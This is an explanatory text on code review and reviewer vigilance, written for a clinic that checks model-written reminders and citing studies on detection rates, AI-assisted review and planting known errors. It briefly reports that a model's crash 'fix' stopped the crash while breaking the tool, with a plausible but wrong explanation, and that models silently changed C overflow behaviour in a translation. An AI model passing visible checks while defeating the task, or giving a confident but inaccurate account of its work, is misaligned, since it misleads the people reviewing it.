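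## Having a person review code

The clinic's program checks are also code, and a language model may well have written them. Suppose the limit is "at most 80" words, but the word-count check accepts only reminders with fewer than 80. The check runs without errors and handles nearly every reminder correctly, but it rejects any reminder of exactly 80 words. To catch such faults, software teams usually rely on code review, in which someone other than the author reads a change before it goes into use.

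### From inspection meetings to pull requests

Code review grew out of the formal inspections of the 1970s and 1980s, which had three steps. Each reviewer first read the code alone and noted suspected defects. The reviewers then met, one of them paraphrased the code aloud, and the group decided which of the suspected defects were real. Finally, the author fixed those.

Today's reviews are lighter. The author submits a proposed change, often called a pull request, and a tool displays the added and removed lines. Reviewers comment when they have time, then approve the change or ask for corrections. *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) studied teams at Microsoft and reported that finding defects was still the main motive for reviewing. The reviews dealt with defects less than expected, though, and also helped spread knowledge and produce alternative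 solutions.

The newer format makes omissions harder to see because the tool highlights only the lines that the author changed. If the clinic raises its word limit to 90, a model might update the instructions for writing reminders but not the checking program. The reviewer then sees one correct edit. To find the missing edit, they have to search for every place that uses the limit.

### Three figures that sound alike

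People often quote three different percentages as if each measured how well code review works. Suppose a team reviews 100 changes, 60 of which contain one defect each. The reviewers write 200 comments, 30 of which point out a defect, and the authors fix those 30.

| Figure | In this example |
|---|---|
| Detection rate: share of defects that reviewers find | 30 of 60, or 50% |
| Share of comments that concern defects | 30 of 200, or 15% |
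| Share of approved changes that are still faulty | 30 of 100, or 30% |

If the reviewers had not made the other 170 comments, the second figure would be 100% and the other two would stay the same. If only 35 of the changes had been faulty, the same 200 comments would give a detection rate of 86%, and 5% of the approved changes would still be faulty.

This difference is central to a dispute over figures from Microsoft. Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford (2015), in *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*, report that only about 15% of reviewers' comments indicate a possible defect, while at least half concern long-term maintainability. They argue that reviews often fail to find the functional problems that should block a change.

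Entropic Thoughts' *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* replies that the 15% is not a detection rate. This main objection is right, because the share of comments that are about defects is compatible with almost any detection rate. The post also claims that if reviews had four comments on average, more than half of them would include one about a defect, which is slightly too high. Four comments would include an average of 0.6 about defects, but some reviews would have two or more. If the comments were independent, about 48% of reviews would have at least one.

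The figure does give some idea of how reviewers spend their time, and Czerwonka and colleagues have reason to question that use of time, since they estimate that reviewing takes each developer about six hours a week. But the share was also low in older inspections, which were more formal than today's lighter reviews. In *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) classified the issues from 88 formal inspections at Lucent Technologies, which made telephone equipment. Only 18% of the issues recorded at the meetings were true defects. Another 60% concerned readability or coding standards, and 22% led to no change.

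### How many defects one reviewer finds

Panko cites seven studies and puts the detection rate for a single code inspector at 20% to 40%, well below the 60% average for spreadsheets. One of the seven, the Lucent experiment, can't support the range because Porter and colleagues never knew how many defects the code contained. They reported defects found per thousand lines instead. The range may still be about right, but it rests on six studies at most.

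Planting defects avoids this problem, because the researchers know how many there are to find. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018), di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues asked 28 professional developers and graduate students to review about 100 changed lines in a small computer game, with three planted functional defects. Together the participants made 37 of 84 possible detections, or 44%, and only one person found the third defect.

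The measured rate would have been much higher if the defects had been like the first two, and close to zero if they had been like the third, so no single percentage will hold for all code. But both sources suggest that one careful reader will miss more than half of the functional defects, so one approval isn't strong evidence that the clinic's checking program works.

### Adding reviewers and sessions

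An obvious remedy is to have more people read the code. Porter and colleagues tested this over 18 months on the new code for a compiler. They randomly assigned each piece of code, about 300 lines on average, to teams of one, two or four reviewers. They drew the reviewers at random from 11 experienced developers. Some pieces went to one team and others to two. When there were two teams, the code's author sometimes repaired the defects the first team had found before the second team inspected it.

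Teams of two found more defects than single reviewers, but teams of four found no more than teams of two. Adding a second two-person team had no measurable benefit. Repairing defects between the two teams' inspections had no clear benefit either. With two-person teams, it raised the median wait for the final meeting from 10 to 20 working days, although only four inspections used that arrangement.

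The result for teams of four is puzzling. Members of the same team rarely found the same defects, and individuals did about equally well in teams of either size, so four people should have found about twice as many defects as two. Porter and colleagues suggest that the larger meetings rejected more of the reported issues, perhaps including real defects. Chance may also have contributed, since only 13 inspections had four reviewers and the number of defects varied widely between pieces of code. The experiment is a good reason not to use four reviewers by default, but it doesn't prove that the third and fourth are useless.

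To find out what did matter, Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections*, built a statistical model of the number of defects that each inspection found. The shares below are calculated from their results:

| Factor | Share of the variation in defects found |
|---|---|
| Team size, number of sessions and repair between them | 2% |
| Length of the code | 16% |
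| What the code does | 12% |
| Presence of two particular reviewers | 18% |
| Unexplained | 52% |

We can learn little about reviewing from the rows for length and function, because longer or harder code probably contains more defects to find. The 18% is more informative. Two of the 11 reviewers greatly affected how many defects a team found, while the way the inspections were organized had almost no effect. The 18% is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers identified these two reviewers from the same data.

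For the clinic, choosing the right person to check its code may therefore matter more than adding a third reader. The number of comments a reviewer makes is a poor basis for that choice, because some of the Lucent reviewers raised many issues, most of which were dismissed in the meetings or classed by the authors as matters of style.

### Bugs that passed review at Mozilla

The third kind of figure, the share of approved changes that later prove faulty, is available for Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. In *Investigating Code Review Quality*, Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues examined 28,127 reviews that approved changes in 2013 and concluded that 54% had missed a bug.

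The team had too many changes to inspect by hand, so it used a program to trace each bug back from its fix. The program looked up the lines that the fix removed or replaced and found the earlier change that had last changed them. If that change came before the bug report, the program counted it as the source of the bug.

The method probably overcounts. Mozilla's tracking system records requests for new features alongside bugs, and the team treated both as bugs. An old line could count as faulty just because somebody rewrote it to add a feature. A hand check of 100 fixes also found that 9% of the suspected sources involved only comments, blank lines or formatting.

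The method can also miss bugs, especially omissions. If a programmer forgot a safety check and the repair only adds it, the program has no removed lines to trace. The method doesn't count bugs that nobody fixed within six months of the study period either.

Even a perfect count of the bugs in approved changes would not give a detection rate, because it leaves out the bugs that reviewers caught before approval. If 54% of the changes had bugs when approved, reviewers would have caught many bugs if 90% had been faulty when submitted, but almost none if 55% had been.

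The team also looked at which reviews were more likely to miss bugs. If their model uses natural logarithms, doubling the number of lines in a change was associated with a rise of about 7 percentage points in the share of reviews that missed a bug. Doubling the reviewer's queue of waiting reviews was associated with a rise of only about 1 point, and doubling the reviewer's experience with a fall of about 1 point. Doubling the number of people commenting was associated with a fall of nearly 9 points.

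These are correlations, and the models explained only 12% to 17% of the variation. A longer change can also contain more bugs, so the 7 points don't show that reviewers read long changes less carefully.

### Size, speed and the author's notes

*The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, AgileConnection's summary of a 2006 study of 2,500 reviews at Cisco, recommends reviewing about 200 lines at a time and never more than 400, going no faster than 500 lines an hour, and stopping after 60 to 90 minutes. Smart Bear Software, which analyzed the data, sold the review tool that Cisco used, so it had an interest in showing that tool-based reviews work well.

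In the study, reviewers found fewer defects per thousand lines when changes were longer or the pace was faster. They may have overlooked more, but short changes may also contain more defects per line. The evidence for going slowly is also weakened by the fact that finding and recording defects takes time, so a reviewer who finds nothing will finish sooner. Porter and colleagues noticed the same problem in the Lucent data, where preparation time was only weakly related to defects found (a correlation of 0.26), and left preparation time out of their model.

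At Microsoft, the share of useful review comments fell as changes included more files, but the decline was noticeable only at 20 or more files. That measure depends on whether the code's author found a comment useful, so it doesn't show how many defects reviewers miss.

Small changes are still a sensible default, since no study here found any harm in them. At the limit of 400 lines an hour, a 4,000-line program written by a model would take ten hours to review, spread over about ten sessions. If the clinic needs only a word counter and a date check, it should ask the model for those two functions, not a general-purpose messaging system.

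About 15% of the Cisco reviews included notes from the author explaining the change, and reviewers found hardly any defects in those changes. Smart Bear thought that authors might have found their own mistakes while writing the notes, or that the notes might have led reviewers to confirm what the author said without asking whether it was right. After reading 300 of these reviews, the company favored the first explanation, because reviewers often argued with the notes or discussed other parts of the code.

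That is some evidence against the second explanation, but we can't tell from written comments what reviewers overlooked. Models may also not get the same benefit, because they can write a fluent explanation without rechecking the code. The reviewer should probably read the clinic's requirements before the model's explanation.

### Separating unrelated edits

Changes often combine several jobs, such as adding a feature and reorganizing old code. In the experiment by di Biase and colleagues, half of the participants received both jobs in one pull request, while the other half received the same edits as two separate requests:

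| | One mixed request | Two separate requests |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found, of 42 possible | 20 | 17 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 |
| Average review time | 853 seconds | 802 seconds |

Only the difference in false alarms was statistically significant. Separating the edits seems to have helped people avoid objecting to correct code, but there is no sign that it helped them find defects. With 14 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction. An earlier study cited by di Biase and colleagues found that students performed review tasks better when changes were separated, in about the same time.

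Separate changes also let the clinic's staff undo the new word counter if it turns out to be faulty, without losing the new date check.

### Who reviews, and in what order

A reviewer's familiarity with the code seems to matter more than the code's layout. Czerwonka and colleagues report that the code's authors considered 33% of a reviewer's comments useful when the reviewer was new to that part of the code, and 67% by the third review. The measure covers more than defects, but it suggests that the clinic should keep the same reviewer for each program.

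The evidence for other common advice is weaker. Reviewers at Lucent worked without checklists, so that experiment didn't test whether checklists help. Porter and colleagues conclude that better techniques for finding defects would help more than further changes to how inspections are organized, but they infer this from the weak effect of organization and did not test any technique. In the experiment on mixed changes, both groups saw the files in GitHub's standard order, so it can't show whether another order would be better.

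A short checklist is still worth trying because it can help the reviewer notice omissions. For the word counter, it could include checking what happens at exactly 80 words, with an empty message, and with a word such as "state-of-the-art". The benefit of reading the tests first is more doubtful. Tests can show what the author expected the code to do, but if a model wrote both the code and the tests, both may contain the same misunderstanding.

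### When reviewers know that a model wrote the code

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people review code differently when they believe a model wrote it. The researchers tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners, who each reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines. People had written all the code before the release of ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot. The researchers labeled some passages as written by an invented AI tool and added the prompt that had supposedly produced them. Other participants saw the same passages without the label.

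Participants looked longer at labeled code. The label added about 15 seconds, or 60%, on a complex passage of 25 lines, but made little difference on very short passages. The researchers also measured how far participants' eyes jumped between stops, since longer jumps suggest skimming rather than close reading. The label had no clear effect on that distance. Many participants said they had reviewed the AI code more thoroughly, but they seem to have read it in the same way for longer.

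The extra time may have helped or been wasted. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files but did not measure how many the participants found. They cite an earlier study in which people who looked longer at buggy code found more bugs, but that is only a correlation.

Expectations also affected what reviewers looked for. Of the 32 participants, 12 said they judged the labeled code by different criteria. Those who trusted AI more tended to look for poor style and inconsistency, while those who trusted it less concentrated on logical errors. A reviewer who assumes that the model got the logic right may therefore spend the extra time checking style and consistency instead of logic.

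Of the fourteen participants who used the prompt in their review, five treated it as a requirement to check the code against, seven as an explanation of the code, and two as both. Checking the code against the prompt is better for finding near misses, because an explanation only helps the reviewer understand what the code does. The clinic should also attach its full list of requirements, since a prompt often leaves some of them out.

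### Starting from an AI review

A model can also review the code first and pass its comments to a person. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested this with 29 developers, who completed 72 reviews of programs containing planted problems. Each review used one of three arrangements:

- The developer worked without an AI review.
- The developer started from a review by GPT-4.
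- The developer started from a review that correctly listed every planted problem. The researchers wrote it, had ChatGPT rephrase it and presented it as automatic.

Developers kept 89% of the issues GPT-4 raised. With its help, they found more minor problems, but the number of serious problems they found did not increase. They also concentrated on the places the AI review had marked, while developers who started without an AI review commented on a much wider range of places. Neither kind of AI review saved time or made developers more confident in their work.

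A later paper, *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), summarizes the experiment as showing that starting from an AI review is counterproductive because reviewers overlook problems elsewhere. That goes further than the main findings, in which Tufano and colleagues report no gain in serious problems found, not a loss. Reviewers may have missed some problems in unmarked places while catching others that the AI had pointed out.

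The experiment was also too small to rule out a useful gain. Each arrangement had 24 reviews, and only about 14 of the 48 planted problems affected what the programs did. The rest were problems such as duplicated code and misleading documentation.

GPT-4 is far behind current models, so a new experiment might well find that AI reviews catch more serious problems. The finding about time is less likely to be outdated, because even a complete and correct list of problems saved no time. Developers still had to understand each comment and check it against the code, and a better model won't remove that work unless people stop checking.

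The shift in attention could become more harmful as AI reviews improve. A reviewer who has confirmed ten good comments has reason to trust the review, but still doesn't know whether it missed an eleventh problem. A sensible precaution is to read the code and write down any concerns before opening the AI's comments. Tufano and colleagues didn't test that order, and it may take longer.

### A translation that looks identical

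Some near misses in code don't show up even in a line-by-line comparison. For *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, published by the security company Trail of Bits in December 2025, an engineer there asked Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 to translate a short C function into Python. The function takes an integer n and returns n + 1. All three produced the same Python function, which also returns n + 1.

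The two functions can behave differently because C integers have a maximum size. On most computers, the largest value of the type used here is 2,147,483,647. If n has that value, the C standard doesn't define what happens when the program adds 1. The result might wrap around to −2,147,483,648, or the program might crash. Python integers can grow as needed, so the Python function returns 2,147,483,648.

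Whether this is an error depends on a requirement that the request doesn't state. If n never reaches the maximum, the translation is correct. It is also correct if the only requirement is to match every result that the C language defines. But if another part of the program relies on the number wrapping around, the Python version will break it. In that case, a correct translation would be:

((n + 1 + 2³¹) mod 2³²) − 2³¹

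For n = 5 this gives 6, and for n = 2,147,483,647 it gives −2,147,483,648.

The models' real failing was that none of them mentioned the difference or asked about it. Their agreement shouldn't reassure a reviewer, because any of them would produce the obvious translation. Reading the two versions side by side helps only if the reviewer knows how both languages handle large numbers. Running both versions with the largest permitted value can expose the difference, if the C program is compiled the way it will be in use.

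The same article describes Claude's attempt to fix a crash that a user had encountered in Vendetect, a tool for detecting copied code. Claude blamed a function that calls itself repeatedly, which can exhaust a program's memory, and rewrote it. The engineer who created Vendetect found the explanation plausible, and the crash disappeared, but the tool now produced no results and failed its tests.

The original function was fine. The crash came from two files whose names differed only in capitalization, which the user's computer treated as the same. Claude's change met the most visible requirement by stopping the crash, but it defeated the program's purpose. The engineer discovered this by running the code and its tests, after the written explanation had seemed right.

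The clinic can use the same approach on its word counter. A reviewer could easily miss the mistake in "fewer than 80", but running the check on reminders of 79, 80 and 81 words would reveal it in seconds.

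## Keeping reviewers alert when errors are rare

If the clinic's programs and model judges work well, the final reviewer will see few faulty reminders, perhaps 10 in 1,000 instead of 50. But people tend to miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare.

When errors are rare, reviewers can miss a larger share of them but still let fewer through. A reviewer who catches 60% of 50 near misses lets 20 through. If only 10 reminders are faulty and the detection rate falls to 45%, five or six get through. That is still a great improvement, though the clinic might have expected four at the earlier detection rate. The greater danger is an unnoticed change, such as a new model version that makes far more errors, because a reviewer used to clean reminders may be slow to catch them.

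### Long sessions and rare errors

Two effects make monotonous checking unreliable, and they call for different remedies. The vigilance decrement means that people detect fewer targets as a session goes on. The low-prevalence effect means that they miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, regardless of how long they have been working.

The psychologist Norman Mackworth demonstrated the decrement in 1948. People watched a clock hand that moved one step every second and reported the occasional double step, which came 24 times an hour. *The Influence of Error Density on Error Detection Efficiency* (Ahr, 1959) reports that the share of double steps they caught fell from 84.3% in the first half hour to 74.2% in the second, then only slightly, to 73.2% and 72.0%, in the next two.

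The double step in Mackworth's clock test lasts only a moment, but a reminder stays on the screen until the reviewer deals with it. When another researcher used signals that remained until people noticed them, the average time to notice didn't increase during the session, though the times varied more. The clinic's reviewer may therefore tire less than Mackworth's clock watchers did. Half-hour sessions are a simple precaution, but the clock test doesn't prove that they're necessary for reviewing reminders.

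The rate of signals also matters in such tasks. In a three-hour simulated radar watch that Ahr describes, people detected 46% of the targets when 10 appeared per hour and 88% when 40 did. Other experiments suggest that people look less when there is less to find. Observers sat in the dark and pressed a key to light a dial briefly, so the experimenter could count how often they looked. Four people given 20 signals an hour looked less often late in the session. Two people given signals at several rates looked most often when signals were frequent. These groups are tiny, but the method measures looking directly.

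Lower alertness doesn't fully explain why people miss more errors when errors are rare. Chan and Chan (2022), in *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search*, had students watch 35 disks that kept changing color and press a key whenever one turned green. The students missed more targets when 10 appeared in 15 minutes than when 60 did. In a later experiment, the researchers also tested alertness with occasional flashes and found no difference in alertness between the high and low target rates. Regular breaks may therefore not be enough to keep a clinic's reviewers from missing rare errors.

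### How far the criterion moves

In July 2026, Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. Each compared a low target rate (1% to 30%) with a medium one (40% to 60%). When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one. The average difference in criterion (medium rate minus low rate) was g = −1.80 (95% CI −2.14 to −1.46).

That is a very large effect, but g is expressed in standard deviations of the participants' scores. A g of 1.80 doesn't mean that c rises by 1.80, so the clinic can't use it in the formulas for H and F. Sensitivity did not differ reliably (g = 0.13, interval −0.11 to 0.37). As far as the data can show, professional searchers shifted their criterion about as much as novices did.

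The true average is probably somewhat smaller. Small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which can happen when researchers publish only striking results. Caruso and colleagues think differences in study design are a more likely explanation for this pattern. They also had usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified. But cancelling an effect of this size would take a great many unpublished failures.

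For the clinic's reviewer, who has a d′ of 2.13, even a modest shift matters. The table assumes 1,000 reminders, 50 of them faulty:

| Criterion (c) | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Near misses caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.20 | 45% | 1% | 22 | 11 |
| 0.81 | 60% | 3% | 30 | 28 |
| 0.40 | 75% | 7% | 37 | 68 |

Lowering the criterion from 0.81 to 0.40 catches seven more near misses but causes 40 more false alarms, or between five and six per extra catch. If only 10 of the 1,000 reminders were faulty, the same change would cause about 28 false alarms per extra catch. At two minutes for each second look, the clinic would spend nearly an hour to stop one more faulty reminder, so it is partly sensible to demand more evidence when errors are rare.

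### Why searchers miss rare targets

The criterion is calculated from people's final answers, which don't show what happened during the search. Someone who looks straight at a target and rejects it gives the same answer, "nothing there", as someone who stops searching before reaching it.

There is good evidence that searchers stop early when targets are rare. In one eye-tracking study with targets in 10% of the displays, 76% of the misses were targets that the searchers had never looked at. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024) cites that study and then tests what happens when people can't end the search. Some of the 193 participants watched shapes drift across a screen for 24 minutes and pressed a key only when they saw a target. Rarity reduced detection about as much as it did with still displays.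 Participants could still have stopped searching mentally, so the experiment doesn't rule out giving up, but it does show that preventing a reviewer from moving on won't solve the problem.

Rarity also affects each kind of target separately. When people search for two targets at once, they miss more of the rarer one, as Chan and Chan found with their colored disks, whereas tiredness or haste should make them miss more of both. A reviewer who often sees badly formatted dates but rarely sees a missing medication list may therefore stay alert to dates while overlooking draft A.

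People may also miss rare errors because their thoughts drift when nothing happens. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) analyzed data from 60 people who each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the search or something else. They received no feedback on accuracy, so they couldn't blame a wandering mind for an error they had just heard about.

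People whose minds had wandered missed more targets. On displays with a target, the group with rare targets also reported more mind wandering. Once the researchers' statistical models included mind wandering, the target rate added little to their predictions.

The paper's title is stronger than its conclusion. Dewis and colleagues say that rarity probably also has a direct effect, because the models that included one predicted the misses almost as well. Mind wandering can't explain the whole pattern, since people answered "absent" faster when targets were rare but more slowly when their minds wandered. The researchers also measured mind wandering without controlling it, so a hard display might have caused both a miss and a report of distraction.

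These explanations can all be true. A form that requires reviewers to copy out the words that meet each requirement makes it harder for them to stop early, and probably harder for their attention to drift. It helps less when reviewers have a strict criterion for flagging errors, because they can copy "keep taking your medication as usual" and decide that it is close enough.

### When people start to flag too much

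Rarity can also make reviewers flag too much. When people sort items that vary gradually and get no feedback, they tend to widen a category as its members become rarer. Psychologists call this prevalence-induced concept change. A reviewer who hasn't seen a real fault for a week might start flagging slightly abrupt closing lines.

Feedback seems to affect which way people shift. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion rose more in experiments where people learned after every display whether they had been right, though the confidence interval for this difference only just excludes zero. When targets are rare, such feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn to expect nothing. Without feedback, people who keep answering "absent" may start to doubt their idea of the target. In visual search, withholding feedback usually shrinks the low-prevalence effect without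 reversing it. Laboratory studies with constant feedback may therefore exaggerate the problem for workplaces where reviewers seldom learn the outcome.

The clinic should tell reviewers about missed errors when they are discovered, so that reviewers learn what they overlook, but it shouldn't confirm every correct approval. The written list of requirements helps keep reviewers from drifting the other way and rejecting acceptable outputs, because a reviewer who objects to an abrupt closing line has to name the requirement it breaks.

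Exaggerating how many errors reviewers missed is riskier. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Peltier and Becker (2017) report an experiment in which researchers falsely told searchers that they had missed a target in 20% of the displays they had correctly rejected. The searchers then found more real targets but also raised more false alarms. At the clinic, false reports would also teach reviewers the wrong requirements.

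### From letters and X-rays to text

Most of these experiments use simple shapes that a searcher can find in seconds. Ahr's thesis is a closer match, because 216 students proofread a chapter about the geography of Canada. Six groups of 36 received versions with different numbers of typing errors. The table covers the first ten pages:

| Errors per five pages | Errors found | Correct words marked as errors, whole group |
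|---|---|---|
| 6 | 71% | 181 |
| 9 | 73% | 133 |
| 15 | 78% | 124 |
| 30 | 86% | 229 |
| 60 | 85% | 174 |
| 120 | 79% | 188 |

Students found a smaller share of the errors when there were few, but they didn't make consistently fewer false marks. If they had only become more reluctant to mark something as an error, both should have fallen, so they may have read less closely.

The effect was also less stable than it appears in the table. For the last five pages, Ahr reassigned the students to versions with 6, 30 or 120 errors in total. They found about 75%, 74% and 80% of the errors, respectively, and the differences were not statistically significant. Even the version with the fewest errors had more than one per page, whereas at a prevalence of 5% the clinic's reviewer may read 1,600 words of reminders for each near miss.

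An older study of people checking dial settings is relevant to the pass in which the reviewer compares values with the records. They caught about 81% of the errors when 1.7% of the settings were wrong, and about 95% when 21% were. So reviewers of text probably also miss more errors when errors are rare, perhaps 10 to 15 percentage points more at the rates in these two studies. The studies don't show how often reviewers would catch meaning errors that occur in one reminder out of a hundred.

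People who oversee AI miss many errors even when errors are common. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. In each round of three tasks, the agent produced one correct program, one that failed the supplied tests, and one that passed them despite a silent defect. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round. After seeing how their first three programs had actually performed, they fixed it in 18 of 35 tasks in the second.

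Two-thirds of the programs were faulty, so rarity can't be the main reason for the misses. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the silent defect remained, participants rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5, so the clinic shouldn't treat a reviewer's confidence as evidence that a batch is clean. Time spent was a better indicator, averaging 10.8 minutes for the defects participants resolved and 5.8 for those they didn't.

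Reviewers may stay alert only briefly after seeing a visible failure. Participants caught a silent defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came right after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct program came in between. However, those 11 tasks came from only six people, and overall the participants did no better after a visible failure than before one. This is only weak evidence that a single reminder to be careful wears off quickly.

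### Remedies with weak or mixed results

Researchers have tried many ways to help people find rare targets. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, review most of the attempts in the table, and Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023), in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, tested the use of rewards:

| Remedy | Result |
|---|---|
| Making people wait before they answer | The effect remained |
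| Showing half of the items at a time | The effect remained |
| Showing people which areas they haven't looked at | They searched no more thoroughly |
| Filming people while they search | They found more targets overall, but rarity did as much harm as before |
| Letting people correct their last answer | It worked in the original study, but other researchers couldn't repeat the result |
| Adding a second searcher | One study found fewer misses and another found no benefit |
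| Giving larger rewards for rarer targets | The effect shrank but did not disappear |
| Asking which item looks most like the target | The effect disappeared, but returned when people also had to say whether that item was a target |

The clinic could easily adopt the first remedy by keeping the "approve" button inactive for 30 seconds, but the evidence suggests that the reviewer would just wait.

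The results for a second searcher are harder to interpret because they depend a lot on how the clinic combines the two opinions. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), pooling several people's judgments of the same images generally reduced misses, but not when only 10% of the images were positive, because individuals already missed more than half of the positive ones. Voting doesn't help when each verdict is more likely to be wrong than right, and the same is true of repeated verdicts from a model judge.

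Another approach is to choose people who are good at the task. Peltier and Becker gave 141 students a search task with targets in 10% of the displays, along with other tests. Visual working memory, attention, introversion and performance on a search with frequent targets together explained more than half of the differences in accuracy. The search with frequent targets was the best predictor (a correlation of 0.67), and it took only 54 displays plus practice. The clinic could compare its reviewers on a short batch in which half of the reminders are faulty. They would catch a larger share of errors in that batch than in everyday work, but their ranking might stay the same.

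### Planting known errors

If people miss errors because they expect none, an obvious remedy is to add known errors. Becker and colleagues tested this in four experiments. In the first, 102 students looked for a T among similar shapes in 250 displays, 10% of which contained one. The students found a larger share of these Ts when the session included another 50 displays that all contained a T. After each added display, a red circle showed them where the T was. The added displays worked about equally well whether they were scattered through the session or grouped in the middle, where half of the displays then contained a T.

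In the later experiments, the students searched for two targets, a T and an O. The benefit depended heavily on which one the researchers planted. When all the planted targets were Ts, students found more of the real Ts but no more of the real Os. In the fourth experiment, 80% of the planted targets were of one kind. Detection of that kind rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other kind rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, but this smaller increase could be chance.

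Eye tracking in the third experiment suggests why. Students looked first at shapes that resembled the commonly planted target, though they didn't inspect more items. They missed the target without ever looking at it in 12.5% of the displays that contained one, down from 17.8%.

The planted targets helped even when the students got no feedback and didn't know which displays were extra. Becker and colleagues conclude that the main benefit comes from making targets seem more common. They still recommend feedback, especially after a miss, because a planted error can't change reviewers' expectations if they don't notice it.

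False alarms didn't increase, but they were already below about 2%, since a T is easy to recognize once somebody looks at it. Earlier research found that bursts of frequent targets raised both detection and false alarms. Near misses are more ambiguous than Ts, so the clinic should expect some extra false alarms.

It is even less clear whether planting errors would help reviewers catch omissions, because planted Ts guide the eye toward T-like shapes and a missing medication list has no shape to look for. Planted omissions may remind reviewers that omissions happen, which could plausibly encourage them to check the requirement list more carefully, but these experiments didn't test this.

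### False threats in airport luggage

Airports in many countries already plant errors on a large scale. Their X-ray machines use a system called threat image projection, which adds the image of a gun or explosive to the X-ray of a traveler's bag. If the screener reports the threat, the system immediately reveals that the image was false. Authorities also track each screener's results, and screeners whose monthly score falls below the standard must take more training.

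Becker and colleagues cite research in which screeners detected more threats at airports with the system than at airports without it, and said that it made the work more engaging. But the airports may have differed in other ways. Governments also keep the performance data secret, so outsiders can't tell which images work best or how often the system should show them.

### Planting near misses in a review queue

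The experiments used far more planted errors than most offices would tolerate. In the first experiment, 50 extra displays raised the share with targets from 10% to 25%. To raise its share of faulty reminders from 5% to 25%, the clinic would have to add 267 faulty ones to every 1,000, which would take about nine hours to read at two minutes each. Reaching 10% would take only 56, or a little under two hours of reading. Nobody has shown that such a small increase works, but it is a realistic place to start.

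The evidence supports the following rules, some more firmly than others:

1. **Plant every kind of error that matters.** Include omissions, wrong values, wrong formats and additions. If the clinic plants only bad dates, it should expect its reviewers to get better at finding bad dates.
2. **Copy real failures.** Start with a correct reminder and make one change of a kind that the model has actually made. A colleague should confirm that the reminder now fails that requirement and no other.
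3. **Scatter the planted reminders at random.** They should look like all the others, with no unusual names or file numbers.
4. **Reveal each one right after the decision.** If the reviewer missed the error, show the requirement and the place where the reminder fails it.
5. **Tell reviewers that the clinic does this.** They needn't know which reminders are false, and secrecy would cost trust once somebody found out.
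6. **Watch the false alarms.** If reviewers flag many more correct reminders without catching more real errors, the planting has only made them jumpy.

For the last rule, the clinic needs to have some ordinary reminders carefully reread, both those reviewers flagged and those they accepted. A high score on the planted errors isn't enough, because reviewers may have learned to recognize them. If the planted errors are similar enough to real ones, the scores can also help estimate how many real errors still get through.

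A planted error that reaches a patient does the same harm as a real one, so the clinic should decide how to remove planted errors before it adds any. Each planted reminder should belong to an invented patient with a complete booking record for the reviewer to check but no working phone number or address, so that it can't reach anyone even if every later safeguard fails. It also needs an identifier that the review screen doesn't display.

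The system should delete each planted reminder as soon as the reviewer flags or accepts it. Before anything goes out, a program should search the outgoing batch for the hidden identifiers and compare the totals. With 1,000 real reminders and 56 planted ones, the reviewer should have made 1,056 decisions, and 1,000 reminders should remain, either ready to send or waiting for repair. If the numbers don't match, the clinic should hold the batch.

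The clinic also has to keep the planted reminders out of its records of the model's errors. Counting 56 invented errors alongside 50 real ones would more than double the apparent error rate, and any new program checks based on those records would partly target errors the clinic had invented.

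## Combining checks and estimating what they miss

A second check is worth having only if it catches errors that the first one misses. Suppose two reviewers each overlook 40% of the clinic's 50 near-miss reminders. If they overlook errors independently, 8 reminders (16%) get past both. If they always overlook the same errors, 20 get past both, as many as would get past one reviewer alone.

Most real pairs fall somewhere between. When both reviewers have the same miss rate m, the share of errors that both miss is

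m² + ρ × m(1 − m)

where ρ is the correlation between their misses, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). With a correlation of 0.4, the two reviewers would both miss about 26%, or 13 of the 50. An error that several reviewers tend to miss together is a shared blind spot.

### What extra readers add

In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko (1999) had 60 students inspect a spreadsheet with eight planted errors, first alone and then in 20 groups of three. Individuals found 63% of the errors and groups found 83%. If three reviewers missed errors independently, together they would find about 95% (1 − 0.37³), so the groups missed more than three times as many errors as independent reviewers would have.

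The meetings explain little of the shortfall. No group found a new error by meeting, and only one dropped an error that a member had found. The groups pooled their members' lists, and those lists overlapped.

Such overlap can arise even if people don't influence each other, because some errors are hard for everyone to find. Suppose each student had an 80% chance of finding each of six of the eight errors and a 12% chance of finding each of the other two. The average student would find 63% of the errors, but three students' merged lists would contain only about 82%. The clinic can therefore have two people read separately and merge their lists without a meeting, although a meeting may still help them remove false alarms.

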